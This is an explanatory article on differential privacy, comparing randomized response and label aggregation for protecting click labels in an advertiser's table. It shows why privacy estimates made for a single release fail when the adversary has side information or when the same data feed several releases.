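# Why differential privacy is needed when the same data feed several releases

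## What does it mean to release data privately, and to release them more than once?

Organisations that hold confidential records often publish something computed from them, such as a count, a table of averages or a trained prediction model. Statistical data privacy is the study of how much such a publication lets an outsider infer about the people in the records. It differs from data security, which deals with break-ins and unauthorised access. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) point out in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* that an outsider can sometimes work out a person's salary or state of health from published statistics alone, without accessing the system that stores the data.

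The best-known formal definition of private data release is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006. Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn have adopted it, and the US government used it for the 2020 census. It requires random noise, which makes results less accurate, so a data holder has some reason to look for a lighter method. One such method is to estimate how much a planned release would help an outsider learn private information, and to publish if the estimate is small. But this estimate covers only one release, and many datasets are used for several.

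### The advertiser's table

Suppose an advertiser shows an ad for a debt-advice service to a million people and keeps a table with one row per person. Most of the columns describe the person and the setting: age band, region, type of phone, and the page where the ad appeared. These are the features, written x, and the advertiser's business partners can already see them. The last column holds the label, written y, which is 1 if the person clicked on the ad and 0 otherwise. The label is private because a click on this ad may indicate money trouble.

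Tables like this are the standard example in research on label privacy. *RPWithPrior* (2026), a paper on predicting numerical labels, also uses advertising as an example. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) reports experiments on a real table of this kind, the Criteo click dataset. It holds over 4 billion records from 24 days, with 39 features each, and only 3% of the labels are clicks. The imaginary advertiser's table has the same rate, so 30,000 of the million people clicked.

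Treating every feature as public is a simplification, because browsing context can be sensitive too, but it reduces the secret to a single bit per person. In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) choose this setting as the simplest one available. They note that it already poses a serious difficulty, because features correlate with labels and an outsider can therefore guess many labels correctly before the advertiser publishes anything.

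### What an outsider believes before and after

A mechanism is any procedure, often randomized, that turns the table into something the advertiser can publish. The output of one run is a release, such as a single number, a column of altered labels, or a trained model. The adversary is anyone, such as a lender or a data broker, who uses a release to infer a particular person's label.

Analyses differ in how much they assume the adversary knows. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) assume that the adversary has the release and all the features, and may also know how labels depend on features in the wider population. They consider this additional knowledge realistic because anyone with a separate dataset for the same task can train a model to estimate that relationship.

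Before seeing a release, the adversary assigns some probability to Dana, one person in the table, having clicked. This probability is the prior, and the adversary's updated probability after seeing the release is the posterior. An adversary who knows only Dana's features x and the population well would use η(x), the probability of a click among people with those features, as the prior. That might be 3% for a typical row and 20% for someone who saw the ad on a page about bankruptcy. Side information is whatever the adversary knows about the data beyond what the privacy analysis assumed. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, list the web, public records and domain knowledge as sources.

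Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior, and it takes its simplest form in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 3% is odds of about 0.031. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing z for the release and holding the features fixed throughout,

P(y = 1 | z) / P(y = 0 | z) = [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] × [P(z | y = 1) / P(z | y = 0)].

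The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this release is if Dana clicked than if she did not. A ratio of 1 leaves the adversary's belief unchanged. A ratio of 3 raises a 3% prior to about 8.5%, and a 50% prior to 75%. Two adversaries with different priors can therefore reach quite different posteriors from the same release.

### Two mechanisms

Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 as a survey technique for questions that people might refuse to answer or answer falsely. In the version that Fioretto and colleagues describe, the respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. The answer is truthful three times in four, and anyone who answers "yes" can say that the answer came from the coin.

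The advertiser can do the same to the click column, by flipping each label independently with probability

π = 1/(1 + e^ε)

and publishing the result. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the flip probability is one half and the published column is pure noise. At ε = 1 it is 0.269, and at ε = 3 it is below 0.05. Warner's coins flip an answer with probability 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, as *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, works out.

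The likelihood ratio is (1 − π)/π = e^ε if Dana's published label is 1, and e^−ε if it is 0. At ε = 1, a published click raises a 3% prior to 7.8%, and a published non-click lowers it to 1.1%. The published table contains about 283,000 clicks, of which about 22,000 are real. The column is still useful because π is public, so anyone can correct for it. The expected number of published clicks is (1 − π) times the number of true clicks plus π times the number of true non-clicks. Solving for the true clicks gives an estimate of 30,000, with a standard error of just under 1,000.

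Label aggregation protects people by grouping them. The advertiser randomly shuffles the rows, divides them into bags of k people, and publishes the features of each bag's members and the exact fraction of them who clicked. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the technique as widely used in practice, and in 2024 they cited Google's and Apple's ad measurement systems as examples.

Suppose Dana is in a bag of eight people that contains one click. If nothing in the features distinguishes the eight, each has a 12.5% posterior probability of having clicked. But at a 3% click rate, with independent clicks, about 78% of bags contain no clicks. For those bags, a published fraction of zero reveals with certainty that none of the eight people clicked. The advertiser may regard that as harmless, but the same disclosure would be harmful in a table where 0 meant "failed the medical test".

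Under randomized response, the likelihood ratio for Dana depends only on ε and her own published label. Under aggregation, it depends on what the adversary believes about the other seven people in the bag, because their clicks and hers go into the same fraction. The advertiser therefore has to make an assumption about the adversary to quantify the risk of aggregation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) avoids that assumption by comparing datasets directly. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

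P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words: changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, give or take δ. The probabilities here come only from the mechanism's own coin flips. The inequality contains no prior and no click rate. It holds for every pair of such datasets, so D and D′ can trade places, and the bound limits decreases in probability as well as increases. (Some authors let D and D′ differ by the addition or removal of a record, others by its replacement.)

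Label differential privacy, or label DP, requires the same inequality only for pairs of datasets that differ in one person's label and are otherwise identical. For Dana, D is the table in which she clicked and D′ is the otherwise identical table in which she did not. Label DP does not protect her features, which is acceptable only if they are public.

When δ is zero, a case known as pure DP, the inequality means that no release can be more than e^ε times as probable under D as under D′. Randomized response reaches this limit but never exceeds it, so it satisfies label DP at its own ε. Label aggregation does not satisfy pure label DP for any ε, because changing one label in a bag always changes the published fraction, which makes an output that was possible under D impossible under D′.

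Combining the cap with Bayes' rule gives the range in which the adversary's posterior must fall.

| ε | Posterior from a 3% prior | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% to 3.3% | 48% to 52% |
| 1 | 1.1% to 7.8% | 27% to 73% |
| 5 | 0.02% to 82% | 0.7% to 99.3% |

The last row shows that the label "differentially private" means little until someone states the ε.

These ranges hold if the adversary already knows everyone's data except the target's, or if people's records are independent of one another (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*). Otherwise the adversary can learn something about the population from a release, and through it something about Dana. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease, and raises the premiums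 of all smokers, including those who took no part in the study. Similarly, if the advertiser's release shows that readers of bankruptcy pages click far more often than other people, an adversary who had not known this will think differently about Dana whether or not her row was in the table. DP limits only the difference that her own row makes.

The second parameter, δ (delta), allows a small exception to the cap. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) shows how bad the exception can be with a mechanism that picks a fraction δ of the records at random and publishes them unaltered. This mechanism satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. In the advertiser's table, a δ of one in a thousand would permit the exposure of a thousand people. For this reason, the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Canonne adds that the mechanisms used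 in practice do not fail in this abrupt way.

Kazan and colleagues note that (ε, δ)-DP is not equivalent to pure DP holding with probability 1 − δ, though the gap is modest when δ is tiny. In their example, with ε = 0.1 and δ of one in ten million, a fully informed adversary whose belief starts at 50% still ends between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%.

If M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and someone applies any function g to its output, the combined procedure also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. This is post-processing immunity. It holds because g's result lands in a given set exactly when M's output lands in the set of values that g maps there, and the definition already covers every event about M's output. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) states the result for randomized functions as well. So an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot weaken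 the guarantee by analysing the release, and the advertiser can train a click-prediction model on the flipped labels without further loss of privacy.

The only requirement is that g not use the secret labels again. Training a model on January's flipped column is post-processing, but training one on the original column is a new release, even if the advertiser thinks of it as an update to the old one.

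### How one table comes to feed several releases

New releases accumulate through ordinary business. The advertiser may send its partners a monthly report that covers mostly the same people, with a few rows added or removed. If a new partner wants the aggregated data and the software reshuffles for each export, the same labels go out again in different bags. When the prediction model becomes outdated, the engineers retrain it on the full table. None of these steps looks like a decision to publish the data again, and different teams may take them without consulting one another.

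Some releases are outside the advertiser's control. The site that displayed the ad may keep its own log of who clicked and publish statistics from it. Steven Wu, in notes on composition and post-processing, describes a medical example in which two hospitals treat some of the same patients and each runs a private analysis on its own records. A patient who attended both has to worry about an outsider who reads both results, but each hospital may not know what the other has published. Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, regard combining several pieces of information, whether from one source or many, as the greatest threat to privacy.

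Kasiviswanathan and Smith use a term from cryptography, "compose securely", for methods whose guarantees still hold when there are other, independent releases. Designers can work on each such method without taking the others into account. An advertiser using one could review the privacy of each report, set of bags or model separately and record how much of the privacy budget each had used. If a method doesn't compose securely, a favourable review of each release might not show whether the releases are private when combined.

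## How is an adversary's uncertainty about a label estimated for one release?

To review a single release, the advertiser needs a number for how much it would help an adversary. The share of labels that the adversary can guess correctly is not a reliable measure of this. It can be very high even when the mechanism satisfies a strict form of label DP, and a high share does not necessarily mean that anything has leaked.

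### Accurate guesses from a private model

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten categories. They treated the images as public features and the categories as private labels. They trained classifiers with several label-DP algorithms, then used each model's predictions on its own training images as guesses of the private labels. The attack's accuracy is therefore the model's accuracy on its training data.

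| Training algorithm | Data | ε | Accuracy on new images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response with outside prior | CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Randomized response with in-domain prior | MNIST | 0.1 | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| PATE-FM | CIFAR10 | 1 | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| PATE-FM | CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 18.6% |

The algorithm in the first two rows refines randomized response by using prior knowledge, such as an existing model's predictions, to favour the more likely categories when it draws a noisy label. PATE-FM trains several models on separate portions of the labels and uses a noisy combination of their predictions to train a final model.

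At ε = 0.1, label DP lets an adversary's belief in a label move from 50% only to between 48% and 52%, so an attack that recovers 87% of the labels seems to contradict the guarantee. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, a 2021 workshop paper also with Busa-Fekete as first author, had already pointed out that an adversary can undo the noise this way, and concluded that the guarantees of label DP are "significantly weaker than they appear".

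Wu and colleagues interpret the result differently. In every row of the table, the model does about as well on new images, whose labels were not used in training, as on the training images. If it had memorised private labels, it should do noticeably better on those. Instead, it has learned what a cat looks like, and anyone who knows that can label a photograph of a cat.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, defend the same position in a dispute over the US census. A working paper had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, so the working paper suggested that the new system might not protect privacy. Bun and colleagues reply that such predictions, like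 the insurer's inference about smokers, rest on a relationship across the population, and that a person's predicted ethnicity can change when they move house.

Wu and colleagues also prove that label DP with positive ε and δ, however small, cannot guarantee any limit below 100% on an adversary's raw accuracy across all datasets. One reason is that features may determine labels completely, so an adversary who knows the relationship can guess every label correctly without looking at the release.

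Their second construction covers an adversary who doesn't know the relationship in advance. Suppose a table contains two groups of 10,000 people, where everyone in the first group has label 1 and everyone in the second has label 0. Randomized response at ε = 0.1 publishes each label truthfully with a probability of only 52.5%. But in each group about 5,250 of the published labels will be true, with a standard deviation of 50, so the majority label is almost certainly correct. A model that predicts it for each group then recovers all 20,000 labels.

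### Advantage over the best guess from features

The remedy is to subtract what the adversary could have achieved without the release. For each person, the best guess from features alone is whichever label is more probable given x. The attack's advantage is its accuracy minus the accuracy of these guesses. Wu and colleagues prove that if a mechanism satisfies label DP with δ = 0, and each person's label is independent of everyone else's data, no attack can have an advantage above

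1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

The proof compares two runs of the mechanism. In one, the table contains Dana's true label. In the other, someone has replaced it with a fixed value, so a guess based on the output cannot depend on her true label and is on average no better than the best guess from her features. Label DP limits how far the probability of any event can differ between the two runs, and the largest difference it permits is the expression above. (With a positive δ, the 2 becomes 2(1 − δ).)

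The limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5. In the first row of the table, where ε = 0.1, at most about 5 of the attack's 86.9 percentage points can be due to the private labels. At ε = 5, the limit is too high to rule out much.

Wu and colleagues then tried the attack on a million rows of the Criteo click data. Because 97% of the labels are non-clicks, an adversary can reach 97% accuracy by always guessing "no click". The researchers therefore gave more weight to correctly guessed clicks, so that any constant guess would score 0.5. The best guesses they could find from the features scored 0.676 on this scale. The attack scored only slightly higher against models trained at ε = 8. At ε = 2 and below, its advantage was negative, even though it still got about 97% of the labels right.

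A negative advantage means that the attack did worse than ignoring the private labels, and a better attack might have had a larger advantage. The models were also poor, and at ε = 2 and below, none did better than predicting a 3% chance of a click for every row. The measured advantage was far below the theoretical limit and so consistent with it, but the experiment can't establish how much a stronger adversary would have gained.

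### Measures that apply to any mechanism

Wu and colleagues' limit starts from a label-DP guarantee, so it does not cover label aggregation, which some organisations use because of technical constraints or regulation. Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues (2023), in *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation*, argue that knowing how much protection this gives could save them from paying for additional safeguards they don't need. (They also describe a way to obtain label DP from aggregation, by giving each row a random weight before adding up the features and labels.)

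Busa-Fekete and colleagues provide measures that in principle work for any mechanism. The first is expected attack utility, the probability that an adversary correctly guesses the label of a randomly chosen row, averaged over the tables the population might have produced and over the mechanism's random choices. They calculate this for the best possible adversary who sees the features and the release, then for the best possible adversary who sees only the features. The additive advantage is the first value minus the second. An individual version holds one person's features fixed, which gives a figure for people like Dana.

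With two possible labels, the additive advantage takes a simple form. Without the release, the best guess about Dana is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. After the release, the same is true of her posterior. So

additive advantage = min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} − E[min{posterior, 1 − posterior}],

where E is the average over possible releases. If the features already determine the label, the first term is zero and no mechanism can have any advantage. Busa-Fekete and colleagues criticise some older measures from cryptography because they lack this property, and so blame the mechanism for what the features reveal.

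The additive advantage is positive only if some release would change the adversary's guess. A release that raises the probability of a click from 3% to 45% adds nothing to this advantage, because the best guess is still "no click". The multiplicative advantage includes such shifts. It is the log of the posterior odds minus the log of the prior odds, which by Bayes' rule equals the log of the likelihood ratio. In the example it is about 3.3, well above the maximum of 1 that label DP allows at ε = 1.

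### Randomized response

For randomized response with flip probability π, the additive advantage for a person with features x is

min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} − π if η(x) lies between π and 1 − π, and 0 otherwise.

The formula reflects the adversary's best strategy. The published label is correct with probability 1 − π, so the adversary should believe it unless a guess based on the features is more likely to be correct.

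At ε = 1, π is 0.269. When a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the adversary's success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.731, an advantage of 0.231. This is the largest advantage possible under randomized response at this ε, and it is half the general limit of 0.46. Wu and colleagues noted that their limit can be loose for two labels, because a guess from features alone is right at least half the time.

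For a typical person in the advertiser's table, with a 3% prior, the additive advantage is zero. It is also zero if Dana saw the ad on the bankruptcy page and has a 20% prior, because a published click would raise that to only 40%, which isn't enough to change the guess. The multiplicative advantage is 1 or −1 in both cases, depending on the published label, because randomized response always multiplies or divides the odds by e^ε.

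### Bags of eight

For label aggregation, suppose first that the features are uninformative, so that all the members of a bag have the same probability p of a 1-label. If the advertiser publishes a fraction α, the posterior for each member is simply α, and the additive advantage is

min{p, 1 − p} − E[min{α, 1 − α}].

With fair labels (p = 0.5) and bags of eight, the second term averages 0.363, so the advantage is 0.137. By this measure, the bags protect fair labels better than randomized response does at ε = 1.

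At a 3% click rate, the additive advantage falls to about 3 in 10 million. Even without the release, the adversary would guess "no click" for everyone, and would change that guess only if more than half the people in a bag clicked, which happens about once in 800,000 bags. But about 98,000 of the advertiser's 125,000 bags (78%) contain no clicks, which reveals the labels of some 784,000 people with certainty and makes the multiplicative advantage infinite in magnitude for each of them.

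| | Fair labels | 3% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive advantage, randomized response at ε = 1 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Additive advantage, bags of eight | 0.137 | 0.0000003 |
| Size of multiplicative advantage, randomized response at ε = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of bags of eight that reveal every label | 0.8% | 78% |

At a 3% click rate, the adversary becomes certain only about people who did not click, and it was already 97% sure that each of them had not. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat the two labels alike, although a click usually reveals more than the lack of one.

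The bags with clicks in them are more worrying, especially when the features are informative. Suppose that Dana, with her 20% prior, shares a bag with seven people whose priors are 3%, and that the published fraction is one in eight. Someone in the bag clicked, and Dana is the likeliest candidate. Given exactly one click, the probability that it was hers is her prior odds divided by the sum of everyone's prior odds:

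0.25 / (0.25 + 7 × 0.031) = 54%.

The adversary now guesses that Dana clicked. Averaged over all the fractions the advertiser might have published, the adversary's success rate for Dana rises from 80% to about 84.6%. Randomized response at ε = 1 would not have raised it.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues work out how quickly these risks fall as bags get larger. When labels are independent of features, the additive advantage is at most √(p(1 − p)/k), where k is the bag size. If p is well away from one half, the advantage falls exponentially in k. When features are informative, the average advantage still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. For an individual in a large enough bag, their bound is also proportional to η(x)(1 − η(x)), so it is smaller for people whose labels are easy to predict.

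The multiplicative advantage takes more care, because its average can be small even when a few labels are completely disclosed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest treating an extreme value as a system failure and making its probability very small, since a large company might publish billions of bags. When everyone has the same p, they find that extreme bags become rare across a table of n people once k is around log(n)/(p(1 − p)), up to a constant. For the advertiser, this is about 475 people per bag. At that size, the expected number of bags with no clicks in the whole table is about 0.001. However, a partner would receive 2,105 fractions instead of 125,000, so it would have much less data to learn from.

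### Estimating η(x) from real data

Every calculation so far has taken η(x) as given. It is unknown in a real table, because each row records only whether one person clicked, not how probable the click was. Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier on unaltered labels. If the classifier outputs 0.2 for a row, they use 20% as the adversary's prior. They can then calculate the posteriors under each mechanism with Bayes' rule, and use them to calculate both kinds of advantage without carrying out an attack.

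The estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the true click probability for some group is 40% but the classifier's output is 20%. At ε = 1, the formula for randomized response then gives an additive advantage of 0 when the true figure is 0.131. An overconfident classifier makes the labels look easier to predict than they are, so the release looks safer than it is. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared a neural network with a much simpler method, which estimates η(x) from the labels of the most similar rows. The results were very close on their large datasets. This supports the choice of method, but two methods trained on the same columns would both miss anything an adversary knows from other sources.

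### How the mechanisms compared

Busa-Fekete and colleagues used two real datasets. KDD12 comes from a 2012 competition to predict clicks on ads, and most of its labels are 0. Higgs contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, some of which produce Higgs bosons, and its labels are fairly balanced. They also generated two synthetic sets of priors, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other concentrated at low values, averaging about 6%.

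They tested randomized response, plain aggregation, and two versions of aggregation that add enough random noise to each bag's fraction to satisfy label DP. They varied ε from 1/16 to 32 and the bag size from 1 to 512. For each setting they trained a model on the altered labels and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random row with label 1 above a random row with label 0. This let them compare how useful the mechanisms were at the same level of advantage.

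The mechanisms had similar trade-offs when privacy was measured by additive advantage. When it was measured by multiplicative advantage, randomized response was the best of the four, and its lead over plain aggregation was wider on KDD12 than on Higgs. The second comparison used the 98th percentile of multiplicative advantage because the maximum for plain aggregation can be infinite. Randomized response therefore did better than aggregation even with aggregation's worst disclosures left out.

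Randomized response at ε = 1 and aggregation in bags of eight produced about equally good models on Higgs. The multiplicative advantage had size 1 for every row under randomized response, but under aggregation it varied, with some rows below 1 and others far above it. On KDD12 and the low-prior synthetic data, a substantial share of rows had very large values. The distributions of additive advantage looked similar for both mechanisms, so an advertiser who checked only that measure would have missed these large multiplicative advantages.

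Busa-Fekete and colleagues offer an intuition for why randomized response does well. For any limit on multiplicative advantage, it shifts the adversary's belief about every label by the full amount allowed, so it releases as much information as the limit permits. Aggregation shifts most beliefs by less than its worst case, so a model trained on the bags learns less for the same risk.

They conclude that, overall, the differentially private mechanisms matched or beat plain aggregation at all or most privacy levels on both measures. This is quite strong evidence against the idea that aggregation gives similar privacy with less loss of utility, because the adversary in both measures has limited knowledge, which should favour aggregation. But the trade-off curves come from only two datasets and concern training a model. If the advertiser only wants the total number of clicks, plain aggregation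 gives the exact number, while randomized response gives an estimate.

The experiments also show that an estimate for a particular dataset can be far smaller than a general limit. At ε = 1, the limit from Wu and colleagues allows an additive advantage of up to 0.46 for any dataset. For one dataset, the formula for randomized response gave 0.00095, nearly 500 times smaller. The general limit is larger because it must also cover tables full of uncertain labels. When most labels in a table are easy to predict, randomized response seldom changes the adversary's guess.

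Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, likewise find that the usual ways of converting privacy parameters into attack risks overestimate those risks. Their bounds account for how well an attacker could do without the release. With these bounds, they could cut the noise by 20% at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification task. The bounds still start from a differential privacy guarantee, whereas the figure of 0.00095 depends on a description of the population and of what the adversary knows.

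### What the estimate assumes

That description assumes that the rows are independent draws from a single population, so one person's label carries no information about another's once the features are known. This might not hold for two people who share a phone. It also assumes that the features are public and that each person has one private label. The adversary knows the population well enough to know η(x), exactly in the theorems and approximately in the experiments, but knows nothing more about any particular person's label.

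The advertiser also publishes only once. Busa-Fekete and colleagues analyse each bag in isolation, on the grounds that the adversary already knows the population and the bags are independent. This works because each person is in exactly one bag. A second set of bags made from the same table would not be independent of the first.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* notes that converting this kind of advantage into a lower bound on a mechanism's ε would be difficult, because the adversary's initial uncertainty about the label differs from row to row. The method also requires calculating the probability of each output given a particular label, which is practical only for simple mechanisms such as randomized response and aggregation.

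Busa-Fekete and colleagues write that their measures' estimates of label uncertainty "won't be correct if the adversary has significant side information" or, "crucially", if several mechanisms use the same data. They say those situations require a more general concept, such as differential privacy.

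## What happens to the estimate when the adversary knows more than assumed?

Side information can make the estimate wrong in three ways. The adversary may predict labels from features better than the advertiser's classifier does. It may already know some people's labels. Or it may know that some labels depend on one another, so evidence about one person is also evidence about someone else. Better predictions and known labels do far more damage to label aggregation than to randomized response, while dependence between labels harms both.

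### Better predictions

The classifier that Busa-Fekete and colleagues use to estimate η(x) can be right on average and still mislead if the adversary has better data. Suppose it assigns a 20% click probability to everyone who saw the ad on a bankruptcy page. A data broker with records of loan applications might split these people in half, with a 40% probability for recent applicants and almost zero for the rest. The estimate for randomized response then misses the broker's advantage over the applicants, as it did when the classifier was wrong about a whole group.

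The estimate can also be too high. If the classifier's output for some group is 50%, the estimated advantage is 0.231. But a broker who can assign each of those people a probability of either 95% or 5% has no advantage, because its own predictions are more reliable than the published labels. It guesses 95% of the labels correctly with or without the release.

In both cases, the multiplicative advantage of randomized response is still 1, but the advantage for bags can grow. In the earlier example, Dana had a 20% prior, and the seven other people in her bag each had a 3% prior. The bag contained one click, which gave Dana a posterior of 54%. If the broker knows from its records that the other seven each had only a 1% chance of clicking, Dana's posterior rises to 78%, even though the broker has learned nothing more about her.

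### Known labels

If the adversary knows for certain that the other seven did not click, the click must be Dana's. Adversaries can get such knowledge quite easily. The site that displayed the ad may have its own log of clicks, or the adversary may have created some of the accounts in the table. Lecture notes for an MIT course give a similar example with average midterm grades for each dormitory. Anyone who knows the grades of all but one of the students in a dormitory can work out the remaining grade from the average.

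In a bag of eight fair labels, for example, an adversary who already knows some of the labels can multiply the published fraction by eight to get the number of clicks, then subtract the clicks it knows about. This leaves the exact number of clicks among the remaining people, as if the advertiser had put them in a smaller bag. The earlier formula for the additive advantage then applies with the smaller bag size.

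Suppose the adversary knows five of the eight labels. One time in four, the other three are all the same and the adversary learns them. Otherwise two of the three match, and guessing the more common label for all three is right two times in three. The success rate is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, which is 0.25 better than a coin toss.

| Other labels known | Advantage over an unknown label, bag of eight | Chance that the bag reveals all the unknown labels | Advantage, randomized response at ε = 1 |
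|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.8% | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 12.5% | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.231 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.231 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.231 |

When the adversary has no side information, the bag protects fair labels better than randomized response does. Once the adversary knows five of the other labels, randomized response is the better protection. An adversary who knows seven can work out the last label with certainty. Its advantage is then 0.5, which is above Wu and colleagues' limit of 0.46 for any label-DP mechanism at ε = 1.

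The reversal happens because the bag's only protection is the adversary's ignorance of the other labels. The published fraction is exact, so each label the adversary learns reduces the uncertainty about the rest. In randomized response, the coin flip that may have changed Dana's label is independent of everyone else's label, so an adversary who knows the other 999,999 labels still has only a 73.1% chance of guessing a fair label correctly. The advertiser could protect bags similarly by adding enough random noise to each fraction to satisfy label DP at ε = 1. An adversary who knew seven of the labels would then be at most 73.1% sure of the eighth.

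At the advertiser's real click rate of 3%, the estimate can be wrong by a much larger factor. The additive advantage from a bag of eight was about 3 in 10 million, but it rises to 0.0009 if the adversary knows six of the other seven labels and to 0.03 if it knows all seven. With randomized response, the advantage remains 0.

An adversary can learn people's labels without targeting anyone. If the site's log covers a random half of the table, each of the other 500,000 people has a 1 in 128 chance of sharing a bag with seven people in the log. The site can then combine its log with the published fractions to learn about 3,900 of these people's labels with certainty. Larger bags would prevent nearly all of these accidental disclosures, but they don't help against an adversary who knows all but one of the labels in a bag.

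Busa-Fekete and colleagues chose their assumption deliberately. They contrast their measures with earlier audits in which the adversary knows every label except the target's. Plain aggregation gives no protection against that adversary, so comparing it with randomized response under a weaker adversary requires an assumption about what the adversary does not know.

### A guarantee for any prior

Kasiviswanathan and Smith show what differential privacy guarantees without such an assumption. They represent everything the adversary knows or believes as a prior probability for each possible version of the whole table. This prior can be any distribution, even an inaccurate one. An adversary who knows seven labels gives zero probability to any table where those labels are different. One who knows that two people share a phone gives more probability to tables where their labels match.

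They then compare two posteriors. In the real case, the mechanism runs on the true table, and the adversary updates its prior with Bayes' rule. In the hypothetical case, someone replaces Dana's entry with a fixed default, such as "no click", before the mechanism runs. The adversary knows about the replacement, sees the same release, and updates the same prior. Kasiviswanathan and Smith measure the difference between the two posteriors by the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any statement about the table. If the mechanism satisfies pure DP, this gap is at most

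e^ε − 1

for every prior, every release and every person.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. A table's posterior probability is its prior probability times the probability of the release given that table, rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. Replacing Dana's entry changes the probability of the release by a factor of at most e^ε for any table, so it changes the rescaling by at most the same factor. Therefore, no table's posterior can change by more than a factor of e^(2ε).

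At ε = 0.1, the largest possible gap is 0.105. At ε = 1 the formula gives 1.72, which is no limit because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The ratios in the proof still give a useful bound. For a label with two values and "no click" as the default, the same reasoning shows that the adversary's odds that Dana clicked differ by a factor of at most e^ε with and without her label. If the adversary would have put the chance at 50% without her label, then at ε = 1 it puts the chance between 27% and 73% with it. The earlier table of posteriors has the same figures, but it started from the adversary's prior and was valid only if records were independent or the adversary knew all the others. Starting from the hypothetical posterior requires neither condition.

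Kasiviswanathan and Smith also prove a converse for small ε. Consider an adversary who knows every label except Dana's and thinks she is equally likely to have clicked or not. With the default in place, this adversary learns nothing from the release, so its belief stays at 50%. A mechanism that keeps the two posteriors close for every prior must therefore keep this adversary's real posterior close to 50%. By Bayes' rule, the mechanism then satisfies DP with a somewhat larger ε. So a data holder who wants this protection against every adversary has to use a differentially private mechanism.

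A positive δ weakens the guarantee. The gap between the posteriors can be larger, up to e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ) for a table of n people. The release can also exceed this limit for at least one person, with probability up to 4√(nδ). The result is useful only when δ is smaller than about ε²/n. For the advertiser's million rows at ε = 0.1, a δ of one in a trillion gives a gap of at most 0.35, with a failure probability of at most 0.4%. A δ of one in a billion is a thousand times smaller than 1/n, but it allows a failure probability of up to 13%.

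These failure probabilities apply only if the adversary's prior fairly describes how the table came about. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a counterexample, due to Dwork and McSherry, in which the prior is badly wrong. Suppose an adversary is sure that nobody clicked except possibly Dana, and the advertiser publishes the total number of clicks with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The published total is near 30,000. The adversary considers such a total almost impossible whether or not Dana clicked, but far more likely if she did, and so becomes nearly certain that she did. If her entry had been replaced by the default, the adversary's probability that she clicked would have stayed at 50%. Kasiviswanathan and Smith do not count this as a privacy violation because the fault lies in the adversary's beliefs. Pure DP prevents it by limiting the likelihood ratio for every output, however improbable.

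### Learning about the world

An older definition of disclosure, which Bailie, Gong and Meng trace to work by Dalenius in 1977 in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (2024), compares the posterior with the prior. By that definition, a disclosure has occurred if a release lets someone determine a record more accurately than they could without it. The health insurer that raised smokers' premiums benefited from such a disclosure. Kasiviswanathan and Smith point out that no mechanism can both publish anything informative about a dataset and limit such changes in belief for every prior. There may always be someone who lacked only the piece of information that was published.

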